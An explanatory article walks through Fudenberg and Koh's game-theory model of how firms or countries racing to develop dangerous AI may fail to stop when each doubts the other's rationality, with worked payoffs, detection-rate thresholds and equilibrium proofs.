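# How doubts about a rival's rationality can drive a technology race to disaster

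## What is a race to ruin, and what makes a rival "crazy"?

A race to ruin is an outcome in which two rivals go on developing a dangerous technology until it destroys them both, although each would have stopped if it had known that the other had. The name comes from *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), which studies the problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their main example is a race between two AI companies, though they note that the players could also be countries, such as the US and China. Each player may suspect that the other is a "crazy" type, which never stops. Fudenberg and Koh proved that when this suspicion is strong enough, two sane players will race until disaster comes.

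The puzzle is why the AI race doesn't slow down when two of the people running it would like it to. It comes from the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. Transformer's newsletter article from that week, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, said on stage with Hassabis that he wished the most powerful systems were five to ten years away, though he expected them in one or two. He said he could not just slow down because it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which the other side slows down too.

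The Davos remarks don't quite match the paper's opening. Fudenberg and Koh, following Transformer, write that Amodei agreed to Hassabis's pause by saying "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." In the World Economic Forum's own transcript, Hassabis says this in reply to the moderator's hope that advanced AI will take longer to arrive, and nobody in the exchange mentions a pause. A separate transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) matches the Forum's. Amodei's doubt about enforcement concerned "geopolitical adversaries", by which he chiefly meant China. He was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work out their own competition. The exchange is therefore a better example of two companies that distrust a third party than of two that distrust each other, so the reading with countries as players fits it more closely.

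### The game in words

Fudenberg and Koh simplify the race to two firms. Both advance their technology at the same fixed speed, so a firm's technology level is the time it has spent in the race. Each firm decides only when to stop. They assume that stopping is final, because a firm that has let its teams and infrastructure go may find it too costly to rebuild them. Throughout, each firm earns a profit that rises with its own technology level and falls with its rival's. A firm that stops can still sell what it has already built, but its income shrinks for as long as the rival keeps improving.

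The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. At every moment of the race there is some chance of a disaster, after which both firms earn nothing forever. Fudenberg and Koh mainly have in mind the extinction of the industry, for example through an AI that improves itself beyond anyone's control, or one that helps somebody build a deadly pathogen. The rate at which disaster arrives, called the hazard (λ), depends only on the technology level of the more advanced firm, which is the frontier. The danger is like a tripwire at an unknown point on the road ahead. Whichever firm reaches it first sets it off for both, however far behind the other is. Once both firms stop, the hazard drops to zero and they keep earning from the technology they have.

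If nobody ever stops racing, any constant hazard above zero eventually leads to ruin, though a smaller hazard takes longer. With a constant hazard λ, the chance of surviving t years of racing is e^(−λt). At a hazard of 5% a year, that chance is about 61% after ten years, 8% after fifty and less than 1% after a hundred.

The less obvious consequence is that a firm that stops alone makes nobody safer. Its rival keeps pushing the frontier forward at the same speed, so the hazard is unchanged and the firm that stopped only falls behind. Stopping improves safety only if the rival stops too.

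While the risk of disaster is small next to the profit from further progress, a firm will carry on whatever its rival does. Once the risk is large, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Doubt about the rival causes harm in this later stage.

### Three games that are easy to confuse

We can see what sort of problem the later stage is by reducing the whole race to a single choice. Each side picks "stop" or "race" once, without seeing the other's choice. In this example, each side gets 10 if both stop and 2 if both race. If only one stops, the racer gets 8 and the stopper gets 0.

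An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides stopping is an equilibrium here, because a side that switched to racing would get 8 instead of 10. Both sides racing is also an equilibrium, because a side that switched to stopping would get 0 instead of 2. So a game can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be bad for both sides. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

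This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to stop if, and only if, the other does. Small changes in the payoffs turn it into a quite different game.

| Game | Best choice if the rival stops | Best choice if the rival races | Both stop | Race against a stopper | Both race | Stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | Stop | Race | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
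| Chicken | Race | Stop | 10 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the rival does, so both sides race and end up with 2 each when they could have had 10. Even a firm guarantee that the rival will stop would not help, because each side would use it to get ahead. In the assurance game, the same guarantee would be enough to make each side stop. Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A collision is the worst result for both, so a driver who is sure that the other will never swerve does best to swerve.

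A reputation for craziness therefore makes a rational opponent give way in chicken but race in the assurance game. The technology race differs from chicken, where a driver who swerves avoids the crash, because the rule about the frontier means that a firm that stops alone is still exposed to the same disaster.

Journalists have tended to call the race a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer described the executives at Davos as trapped in one, and Axios used the label in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hassabis's answer doesn't really settle whether the label is right. Somebody who would welcome a pause that everyone joined prefers both sides stopping to both sides racing, and that preference holds in all three games. To tell the games apart, we need to know what a company would do if its rivals had already stopped and it could still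 race ahead.

Anthropic came closer to answering it in June 2026. In a blog post reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause development. It added, in a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, that if there were systems for verifying a slowdown, it expected to slow down or pause when other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. That is a plain statement of an assurance-game preference. By September, the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to say these things. Fudenberg and Koh's argument doesn't depend on such statements. In their model, the payoffs make a firm want to stop if its rival stops, once the hazard outweighs what the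 firm would gain by continuing alone.

### Doubt about the other side

So far each side has known what the other wants. Game theorists usually assume something stronger, common knowledge of rationality: both sides are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The later conditions can matter. Suppose Ann and Bob are both rational, and each knows that the other is, but Ann thinks Bob doubts that she is. She may then expect him to race out of fear, and her best reply to that is to race too.

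Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption at its first step by letting each firm be one of two types. A firm's type is its character, which it knows but its rival doesn't. A rational type maximises its expected payoff and would stop if it knew the other had stopped. A crazy type never stops, whatever it sees or expects. Each firm is rational with probability p, independently of the other, and both firms know p.

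"Crazy" here describes a rival's behaviour, not its leaders' mental health. A rival might never stop because its leaders don't believe in the danger, have orders to continue, or value winning above surviving. In each case they might reason flawlessly from where they start, and their behaviour looks the same from the outside. The trouble can begin even if nobody is crazy, because a rational player acts on the belief that its rival might be. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a US Treasury official expressing a belief of this kind: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

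Odds are often more convenient than the probability p. The prior odds that the rival is rational, meaning the odds before any news comes in, are ℓ = p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. Fudenberg and Koh called this quantity "trust" in the first version of their paper, in July 2026, and "perceived rationality" in the August revision. "Trust" is shorter, but here it means only these odds, not liking or loyalty.

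### How much doubt is too much?

The earlier assurance game has payoffs of 10, 8, 2 and 0. If a rational rival would stop, then the rival stops with probability p and races with probability 1−p.

- Stopping pays 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which is 10p on average.
- Racing pays 8 with probability p and 2 otherwise, which is 8p + 2(1−p) = 2 + 6p.

Stopping is at least as good as racing when 10p ≥ 2 + 6p, which means p ≥ 1/2. At p = 0.6 stopping is worth 6 and racing 5.6, so two rational players can both stop, each correctly expecting the other to stop if it is rational. At p = 0.4 stopping is worth 4 and racing 4.4, so a rational player will race even if it expects a rational rival to stop.

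When p, the probability that a rival is rational, is below 1/2, racing is the only equilibrium, even if rational players can choose to stop some of the time. Let q be the probability that a rational rival stops. The overall chance of facing a rival who stops is then pq, which can never be larger than p. Stopping has an expected payoff of 10pq and racing has one of 2 + 6pq, so stopping is at least as good as racing only if pq is at least 1/2. No value of q makes this possible when p is below 1/2, so every rational player races, whatever it expects a rational rival to do.

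When p is above one half, racing is still an equilibrium. If each side expects even a rational rival to race, stopping yields 0 and racing yields 2, whatever the value of p. This bad equilibrium would exist even if both sides were certain of each other's sanity. Doubt removes the good equilibrium, in which both sides stop, once p falls below one half. At p = 0.4, there is a 16% chance that both players are rational, and in that case they still race and get 2 each, when they could have had 10 each by stopping.

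The cut-off of one half depends on the payoffs in this example. Stopping gains 10 − 8 = 2 over racing if the rival stops, and loses 2 − 0 = 2 if the rival races. To justify stopping, the odds that the rival is rational must be at least the loss divided by the gain, here 2/2 = 1, which means p = 1/2. If the payoff for racing against a rival that stops rises from 8 to 9.5, the gain from stopping shrinks to 0.5. The odds must then be at least 4, so p must be at least 0.8, even though neither side has become less rational.

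### What the full model adds

The one-shot game leaves out time, so a firm has no chance to learn what its rival has done. In the full model, a firm can stop at any moment, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay that averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. The news is reliable, but a firm that has heard nothing can't be sure whether its rival is still racing or has stopped without the news having arrived yet.

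Hearing nothing can still be evidence about whether a rival is rational. Suppose that the odds start even, that a rational rival would have stopped on the first day, and that news of a stop takes six months on average to arrive. If the rival did stop, the chance of having heard nothing after a year is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. If it is crazy, the chance is 100%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these chances, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.135, and the probability that the rival is rational falls from 50% to about 12%. If the rational type had also planned to race, a year of silence would have been equally likely from either type, and the odds would not have changed. In an equilibrium of the full model, called a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each firm's plan must be its best one at every moment given what it then believes,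 and its beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from the rival's plan and the news so far.

When the race unfolds over time, a firm also has two options that the one-shot game lacks. It can stop first, without knowing whether the rival has stopped or will, in the hope that a rational rival follows once it finds out. Or it can wait and verify, racing on until it learns that the rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground until the rival finds out. A firm that waits keeps advancing the frontier and raising the hazard, even if its rival stopped long ago.

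## When would rivals who trust each other's rationality stop?

Fudenberg and Koh proved that if neither firm can be crazy, and each sees at once when the other stops, the race has a ceiling, a level of technology that neither firm passes in any equilibrium. The ceiling is finite as long as the danger eventually outgrows the profit from further progress. It isn't a safe level, and it can be well beyond the point where both firms would have liked to stop. But it rules out racing to ruin, so it is the natural benchmark for measuring the effect of doubt. These proofs come from the August 2026 version of the paper. MIT Economics' *Working Papers* dates the latest revision to November.

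### What a firm gains and risks by going on

A firm's yearly profit is π(own, rival), which depends on its own technology level and its rival's. The hazard when the frontier is at level t is λ(t), which never falls as the technology advances. The discount rate r measures how much less a firm values later profit. At r = 0.1, a steady profit of 1 a year forever is worth 1/r = 10 today. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, so a firm's future profits are worth its current yearly profit divided by r.

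Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped, and the firm is deciding whether to race on for one more short time, dt. Racing on raises its yearly profit by a fraction g·dt, where g is the growth rate of profit from its own progress while the rival's level stays fixed. It also carries a chance λ·dt of losing everything. The firm's future is then worth (1 + g·dt)(1 − λ·dt) times what it was, or roughly 1 + (g − λ)dt. So the firm should race on while g is above λ and then stop.

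The discount rate drops out of the rule because it shrinks the future equally whether the firm stops now or a moment later, so a more patient firm stops no sooner. The rule also allows an alarming level of danger. If profit grows by 30% a year, a firm will accept a hazard of 20% a year, because it counts only its own profit and is neutral about risk.

The ceiling, τR, is the first date at which g is no longer above λ when both firms are at the same level. A firm would stop at τR if it always judged the next step by assuming that its rival would stay where it is now. This is the most optimistic assumption the firm could make about continuing to race, because a rival's progress can only hurt it.

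The ceiling is also where the race turns from something like a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### Why neither firm passes the ceiling

The proof uses backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and working backward. It requires two assumptions about profit. First, as a firm pulls further ahead of a given rival, its gain from progress falls relative to the hazard, so a firm with reason to stop won't later have reason to continue. Second, a firm's proportional gain from its own progress is never smaller when its rival is more advanced.

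The last firm to decide is one that reaches the ceiling after its rival has stopped, either there or earlier. It gains no more from going on than it would against a rival at the same level. At the ceiling, even that gain doesn't exceed the hazard, so the firm stops immediately.

Suppose instead that firms A and B are both still racing when they reach the ceiling, and that A's plan gives it some chance of going further. If A stopped at the ceiling, B would see that it was the only firm still racing and would stop too, for the reason just given. A would then keep its current profit forever, free of danger.

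Past the ceiling, the hazard outweighs the gain, so A loses by going on even if B stays where it is. That is A's best case, because if B advances, A's profit falls and the danger may continue after A has stopped. Any plan to pass the ceiling is therefore worse for A than stopping at it, whatever B intends to do, so no equilibrium can include such a plan.

For this to work, A has to know that B is rational and will see the stop. A doesn't need to know what B thinks of A, because once A has stopped, B's decision no longer depends on anyone else. This requires much less than common knowledge of rationality. Fudenberg and Koh note that the result extends to more than two firms, though each extra firm adds another layer of trust. With three, the first to stop must trust a second to stop in the expectation that the third will. The argument fails if A suspects that B is crazy, because A can't then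 count on B to follow. It also assumes that stopping is final. If A could secretly start again, B would have no reason to treat A as out of the race for good.

The race also continues at least to the point where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never got beyond its starting level. The last firm to stop has a rival at or above that starting level, so it gains at least as much from progress as the monopolist would. The two firms also cannot stop together before that point. If each expected the other to stop on a certain day, either would do better to wait a moment before stopping, see the other stop, and then race on alone.

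The firms may stop on different dates between the floor and the ceiling, with both dates below the ceiling. Otherwise, they stop together at the ceiling. In every equilibrium they stop together at the ceiling if doing so leaves a firm better off than being the first to stop at any earlier date.

### How far trusting rivals can go

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is a contest for shares of a growing prize. The prize for a firm at level x is e^(0.3x), so it grows at a rate of 0.3 a year as the firm's own technology advances. The firm's share of the prize is e^(γ·own)/(e^(γ·own) + e^(γ·rival)), where γ measures how sharply the market rewards a lead. At γ = 0 the firms always split the prize evenly. Here γ = 1, the discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so λ(t) = 0.2e^(0.4t).

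When the firms are level, each has half the market. Progress raises a firm's prize at a rate of 0.3 and its share at a rate of γ/2 = 0.5, which makes g = 0.8. The ceiling is where the hazard catches up:

0.2e^(0.4t) = 0.8, so t = ln(4)/0.4 ≈ 3.5.

For the floor, the rival stays at level zero and the gain in share shrinks as the firm's lead grows. The condition becomes 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4t), which holds at t ≈ 1.9.

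For comparison, a third stopping point is where the two firms would stop if they could commit to stopping together. Neither could then take share from the other, so the growth of the prize would be the only reason to continue. They would stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, at t = ln(1.5)/0.4 ≈ 1.0. The chance of disaster by each stopping point can be calculated by adding up the hazard until then.

| Stopping point | Technology level | Hazard there | Chance of disaster on the way |
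|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

With these numbers, every equilibrium ends at the ceiling. A firm that stopped first at the start would expect profits worth about 1.0 in today's terms. Stopping first is more profitable the later it happens, and planning to stop at the ceiling, where the rival stops too, is worth about 3.6. But the binding agreement would give each firm about 5.3, and stopping together on the first day would give each 5.0. So two perfectly rational firms, each certain that the other is rational and able to see its every move, run a 78% risk of disaster and expect lower profits than if neither had raced.

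Trust in each other's rationality caps the race, but the cap depends on how fierce the competition is. At γ = 0, the ceiling and the floor both fall to 1.0, the same stopping point as under the binding agreement, so the whole range from 1.0 to 3.5 is due to competition for market share. If the contest is much steeper, with γ above about 1.8, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms stop at different times, both short of the ceiling. A higher hazard either lowers the ceiling and the floor or leaves them unchanged.

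The result also depends on the danger ending when everybody stops. In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh instead let it persist at the level it had reached by then. A firm that stops now only avoids making the danger worse, so it compares g with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the speed at which the hazard is rising. In the contest above, that ratio never exceeds 0.4, while g stays at 0.8 as long as the firms are level, so there is no finite ceiling. The benchmark fits a technology that is dangerous to develop much better than one that remains dangerous once it exists.

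### When news of a stop travels slowly

The proof fails as soon as news of a stop takes time to arrive. A firm that stops at the ceiling then falls behind a rival that is still racing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh study this with a simpler formula for profit,

π = e^(α·own − β·rival).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. The hazard is a constant λ, larger than α. The gain g is always α here, so the hazard outweighs it from the start and the ceiling is at date zero. We can think of date zero as the moment a longer race reaches its ceiling. With instant detection, both firms would stop at date zero.

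This case is called stationary because the rivals face the same choice at every date if we measure values per unit of current profit. That choice depends on three values.

- **Racing forever.** If neither firm ever stops, profit grows at α − β, while discounting and the danger of disaster together wear down its value at r + λ. The total is V_R = 1/(r + λ − α + β).
- **Stopping unnoticed.** If a firm stops and its rival never finds out, its profit shrinks at the rate β under a continuing danger. The total is V_S(0) = 1/(r + λ + β), which is always less than V_R.
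- **Stopping first.** If the rival is rational and will stop as soon as it detects the stop, the firm's position improves at the rate ω. From that moment its profit is steady and safe, and worth 1/r per unit. The total is V_S(ω) = (r + ω)/(r(ω + r + λ + β)).

In the last formula, the firm earns a profit of 1 per unit of time until detection. In each short interval dt, it also has a chance ω·dt of gaining the safe future, worth 1/r, so its expected gain is 1 + ω/r per unit of time. Discounting, danger, erosion and the chance of detection together reduce the value of later gains at the rate ω + r + λ + β. Therefore V_S(ω) = (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ + β).

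Stopping first beats racing forever when V_S(ω) is greater than V_R. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives

(r + ω)(r + λ − α + β) = r(ω + r + λ + β),

and most of the terms cancel, leaving the critical detection rate

ω = rα/(λ − α + β).

For r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this is 0.05/0.75 = 1/15. (These are the paper's own numbers, but they don't meet its stated condition that r should exceed α − β. The formulas need only r + λ to exceed α − β, and it does.) Racing forever is worth 1.18. If we read the rates as yearly, the value of stopping first depends on the delay as follows.

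| Average delay before the rival finds out | Detection rate ω | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| It never does | 0 | 0.74 |
| 15 years | 1/15 | 1.18 |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 3.24 |
| 1 year | 1 | 4.68 |
| 1 month | 12 | 9.06 |
| None | Unlimited | 10 |

If detection is slower than the critical rate, racing forever is an equilibrium. When each firm expects the other to stop only after hearing that its rival has stopped, neither gains by stopping first, so neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Stopping today is also an equilibrium, however slowly news travels, because each firm does best to stop today if it expects the other to do the same. The one-shot assurance game had the same two outcomes, but here fast enough detection removes the bad one, because a firm can stop first and expect the other to follow.

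In this example, news can travel very slowly and still give rivals reason to stop. At a hazard of 1 a year, disaster comes after one year on average, and news that takes 15 years on average has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving first. Even that chance is enough to justify stopping, because a safe future is worth 10 and racing forever only 1.18. At these rates, rivals who trust each other completely would keep racing to disaster only under extreme secrecy.

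The critical rate is higher if the hazard barely exceeds the gain from progress and rivals hardly hurt each other's profits. With λ = 0.51 and β = 0.01, for example, it is 2.5, so news must arrive within about five months on average. The critical rate rises with the gain from progress, α, and with impatience, r. It falls as the technology becomes more dangerous, because a firm that has stopped faces the danger from its rival only until the news arrives, whereas two firms that never stop face the danger for as long as they last. For the same reason, it falls as rivals erode each other's profits more.

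### Waiting for the other to go first

Above the critical rate, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and Fudenberg and Koh proved that in the stationary case every equilibrium ends in a stop. If some equilibrium had a real chance of neither firm ever stopping, then after a long enough silence a firm could be almost sure that its rival either had already stopped without the news arriving or would never stop unless it saw the firm stop first. Stopping is best if the rival has already stopped, and it is better than racing forever if the rival is waiting for the firm to stop first. The firm would therefore stop, which contradicts the assumption that both might race forever.

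Each firm would still rather stop second, because the firm that holds out keeps improving its product while the other stands still. The game becomes a war of attrition, in which both sides want the fight to end but each wants the other to concede first. If news that a rival has stopped takes a year on average to arrive, stopping first is worth 4.7, while a firm that is still racing when its rival stops, and stops when it hears, can expect 6.9. If the news takes a month, the values are 9.1 and 9.6. Faster news reduces the advantage of stopping second, roughly in proportion to the delay, because the second firm has less time to pull ahead before it learns that it should stop.

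The cost of holding out doesn't shrink in the same way. While both firms race past the ceiling, each loses value at a rate of (λ − α + β)/r, which is 7.5 a year per unit of current profit in the example. A month of this costs about 0.6, while the gain from outlasting the rival is only about 0.5 with monthly news, so it makes no sense to hold out for long. If news arrives ten times faster, the gain is about a tenth as large, and so is the time for which holding out could be worthwhile. The expected overshoot, the distance by which the frontier passes the ceiling, is therefore of order 1/ω, meaning that at high detection rates it is at most some fixed multiple of the average detection delay.

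Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to bound the overshoot in every equilibrium. They divide the time after the ceiling into equal blocks. The chance that both firms keep racing to the end of a block is at most a fixed fraction, because otherwise a firm would have done better to stop at its start. The chance that the race lasts therefore falls geometrically with the number of blocks. To bound the total overshoot, they add the average delay before the second firm hears that the first has stopped.

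For the numbers above, the order 1/ω guarantee begins only when news takes less than about 20 days on average, and even then it is loose. When news takes a week on average, the guarantee limits the expected overshoot to about five months, which at a hazard of 1 a year could still mean a 35% chance of disaster. When it takes a day, the limits are about 15 days and 4%. These figures are for the worst equilibrium that the proof can't exclude, so the actual overshoot may be much shorter. In the best equilibrium, both firms stop at the ceiling together and there is no overshoot.

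## How does doubt make racing the only equilibrium?

Two firms that are certain of each other's rationality can always stop together at the ceiling, however slowly news travels. But Fudenberg and Koh proved that when each firm thinks the other is likely enough to be crazy, no equilibrium includes a stop, so two rational firms race until disaster. If the firms trust each other somewhat more, both stopping together and racing endlessly are equilibria. With still more trust, no equilibrium makes endless racing certain for rational firms, though some chance of it may remain.

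The proof covers the stationary case, in which a rational firm stops as soon as it learns that its rival has stopped. As before, p is the probability that a rival is rational, and trust is the odds ℓ = p/(1−p).

### What a firm gains or loses by stopping

In the earlier example (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25), if news takes two years on average to arrive (ω = 0.5), racing forever is worth V_R = 1.18. Stopping is worth V_S(0) = 0.74 if the rival never stops, V_S(ω) = 3.24 for the first to stop if the rival is rational, and 1/r = 10 if both stop together.

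Doubt makes one more value important, which is the value of waiting and verifying beside a rival that has just stopped. The calculation is the same as for stopping first, except that the firm's profit grows at the rate α until the news arrives, instead of shrinking at the rate β. The total is

V_W(ω) = (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ − α) = (r + ω)/(r(ω + r + λ − α)).

At ω = 0.5 this is 0.6/0.11 = 5.45, well below 10. The firm pulls ahead of its rival while it waits, but the danger now continues only because the firm is still racing. At these rates, disaster is twice as likely as the news to come first.

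Against a crazy rival, waiting costs nothing compared with racing. The news never comes, so the firm races forever and gets V_R.

| | Rival is crazy | Rival is rational and stops now | Rival is rational and stops only when it hears of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0.74 | 10 | 3.24 |
| Wait and verify | 1.18 | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Advantage of stopping | −0.44 | 4.55 | 2.07 |

Suppose each firm expects a rational rival to stop today. Stopping is then worth p/r + (1−p)V_S(0) on average, and waiting is worth pV_W(ω) + (1−p)V_R. Stopping is at least as good when p(1/r − V_W(ω)) is at least (1−p)(V_R − V_S(0)). Dividing both sides by 1−p turns this into a condition on trust, ℓ ≥ ℓ_J, where

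ℓ_J = (V_R − V_S(0))/(1/r − V_W(ω)).

This is the joint-stop threshold. In the example it is 0.436/4.545, or about 0.096, which corresponds to a probability p of about 8.7%.

Now suppose that a rational rival will stop only after it hears that the firm has stopped. Stopping first is worth pV_S(ω) + (1−p)V_S(0), and never stopping is worth V_R. The same steps give the first-stop threshold,

ℓ_F = (V_R − V_S(0))/(V_S(ω) − V_R),

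which is 0.436/2.067, or about 0.21, a probability of about 17.4%. Below the critical detection rate of 1/15, no amount of trust is enough, and ℓ_F is infinite.

Both formulas follow the rule from the one-shot game, in which the odds must be at least the loss divided by the gain. The loss is V_R − V_S(0) in both, because it comes from stopping when the rival is crazy and will never stop, so only the gain differs. When both firms stop together, the firm gains by not racing on, dangerously and pointlessly, after its rival has stopped. The gain from stopping first is that it leads the rival to stop too, when that rival would otherwise have raced forever.

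A firm loses little here by stopping in vain. If the rival is crazy and the hazard is 1 a year, the industry will last only about a year on average whatever the firm does, so the firm gives up some profit over only that short time. If the rival is rational, a stop can save a future worth 10. So with these numbers a firm will join a joint stop even if it is 90% sure that its rival is crazy. With other payoffs, it may need to be far more confident that its rival is rational, especially if the hazard barely exceeds the gain from progress.

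The loss also depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop, even if they later decide that their rival is crazy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and resume, but its model has no crazy types, so it doesn't show how much the option to restart would help here.

### How doubt changes the game

A simplified version of the race shows where the three levels of trust come from. Suppose a rational firm has only two plans, to stop today or to wait and verify. The payoffs below are averages over the rival's two types, rational and crazy. The column headings describe only what a rational rival does, because a crazy one always races.

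| Chance that the rival is rational | Both stop | Wait while the rival stops | Both wait | Stop while the rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| 13% | 1.94 | 1.73 | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 5.37 | 3.32 | 1.18 | 1.99 |

At 13%, between the two thresholds, this is an assurance game. A firm does best by stopping if a rational rival stops (1.94 against 1.73) and by waiting if a rational rival waits (1.18 against 1.07).

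When each firm sees a 5% chance that its rival is crazy, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing until there is proof that the rival has stopped is the better plan whatever a rational rival does, although both firms would be slightly better off if both stopped. A firm would still stop at once if it knew that its rival had stopped. But it doesn't know, and it considers a crazy rival likely enough that it prefers to keep racing.

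The dilemma exists only in a narrow range of p, from about 4.7% to 8.7%. In this range, two rational firms would both gain from a binding promise that every rational firm stops today, but without one each would wait for proof. Stopping together beats endless racing when ℓ(1/r − V_R) is larger than V_R − V_S(0), which here requires p to be above about 4.7%. Below that, even a binding promise would leave a rational firm worse off than endless racing, because the other firm would so rarely keep it.

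At 50%, stopping is the better plan whatever a rational rival does, so rational firms would stop if these were the only two plans. The actual race is more complicated because a firm can also delay stopping in the hope that its rival stops first.

### Why nobody stops when trust is low

With only two plans, low trust rules out a stop. In the full game, a firm can stop on any date, choose the date at random, or race for a year and stop if it has still heard nothing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that even with these options, no arrangement can get a stop started when ℓ is below ℓ_J, because a rational firm that has heard nothing always does better to wait and verify than to stop.

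This rules out every stop. Crazy firms never stop, and news of a stop can arrive only after a firm has stopped, so the first stop in any equilibrium would have to come from a rational firm that had heard nothing. If such a firm never stops, no firm ever gets news to respond to.

**What a silent rival might be doing.** Take a rational firm A that is still racing at date t and has heard nothing from its rival, B. Any equilibrium includes some plan for B if B is rational. Let F(t) be the chance that this plan has led a rational B to stop by date t. A hasn't stopped yet, so B can't have received any news that would change its plan. There are three possibilities, which A weights by Bayes' rule:

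- B is crazy, with weight 1−p.
- B is rational and still racing, with weight p(1−F(t)).
- B is rational and stopped at some earlier date c, but the news hasn't arrived. For each such date, the weight is p times the chance that B stopped then, times e^(−ω(t−c)), the chance that the news is still on its way.

The weights may add up to less than 1, because A can rule out any stop it would already have heard about, but only their proportions matter. A learns nothing from having survived so far, because A has been at the frontier the whole time and the hazard has been the same whatever B was doing.

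**If B is crazy,** stopping costs A the loss already calculated, V_R − V_S(0) = 0.44.

**If B has already stopped,** A would do better to stop at once than to wait. If B stopped only a moment ago, the advantage of stopping is 1/r − V_W(ω) = 4.55. If B stopped earlier, at time c, the advantage is larger by a factor of e^(β(t−c)), because B has fallen behind and A's profit is higher. But an earlier stop is also less likely to have gone unnoticed, and this chance falls at the rate ω. As long as ω is at least β, the chance falls at least as fast as the advantage grows. If B stopped two years ago, for example, the advantage is 1.65 times as large, but the chance that A has heard nothing is only 37%. The product is 0.61, so this possibility counts for less in A's decision than a stop that has just happened. Weighted by the chance that A hasn't noticed it, a stop by B never favours stopping by more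 than 4.55 times the original chance that B made it.

**If B is rational and still racing,** the comparison depends on when B would stop of its own accord. Let τ be the time left until then, which may be infinite. If A stops now, the danger ends when B hears about it or reaches its own stopping date, whichever comes sooner. If A waits, both race until B stops, and A then races on alone until it hears. In the example, the advantage of stopping now is

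2.07 + 6.76e^(−1.85τ) − 4.28e^(−0.85τ).

The 2.07 is A's gain from stopping first when B would never have stopped on its own. The 6.76 term is A's extra gain, once it has stopped, from the chance that B stops before hearing the news. The 4.28 term is what A would have gained from B's stop if A had waited for it.

The advantage is 4.55 if B is about to stop, since A has least reason to stop first when B will soon stop anyway. It falls to about 1.26 if B will stop in 1.2 years, then rises towards 2.07 as B's stop moves further into the future.

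Whatever the numbers, the term with the plus sign fades faster than the one with the minus sign, so the curve can turn only once, from falling to rising, and its highest point is at one of its ends. At τ = 0 the advantage is 1/r − V_W(ω), and when τ is infinite it is V_S(ω) − V_R. These are the two gains in the threshold formulas. If A is unsure when B will stop, A's average advantage can't exceed the larger gain either.

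**Adding up.** Call the larger gain M. The chances that a rational B has stopped and that it is still racing add up to p, so after weighting, all the possibilities that favour stopping are worth at most pM. The crazy case counts against stopping by (1−p)(V_R − V_S(0)). So the weighted advantage of stopping over waiting is at most

pM − (1−p)(V_R − V_S(0)).

This is negative whenever ℓ is below the smaller of the two thresholds, (V_R − V_S(0))/M. Here that threshold is ℓ_J, and M is 4.55. At p = 5%, the gain is at most 0.05 × 4.55 = 0.23, while the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.44 = 0.41.

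The same calculation holds at every date and for any plan B might have. Each side would stop as soon as it heard that the other had, but neither ever stops first, even with some small probability. The race therefore continues, and if the hazard is constant and above zero, disaster is certain.

The argument needs only A's own doubt about B. A doesn't have to wonder what B thinks of A, or fear that B will race out of fear. Rational and crazy rivals both stay silent in this equilibrium, so years of racing make neither firm more suspicious than it was at the start.

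The proof's bound on the case of an old, undetected stop fails when ω is below β, because the stakes of such a stop then grow faster than its chance of going unnoticed shrinks. In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh instead compare stopping now with stopping after a very short delay. They reach the same conclusion, except that the joint-stop threshold stays at its value at ω = β.

### When a joint stop becomes possible

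At or above ℓ_J, rational firms can stop together. To prove this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rational firms all plan to stop today and ask whether one of them could do better by waiting for some time σ, stopping earlier if it hears that its rival has stopped.

Waiting a little longer to stop benefits the firm if its rival is crazy, because stopping would achieve nothing. If the rival is rational, it has already stopped, and waiting harms the firm because it is running the risk alone. The longer the firm waits without news, the more reason it has to think its rival is crazy.

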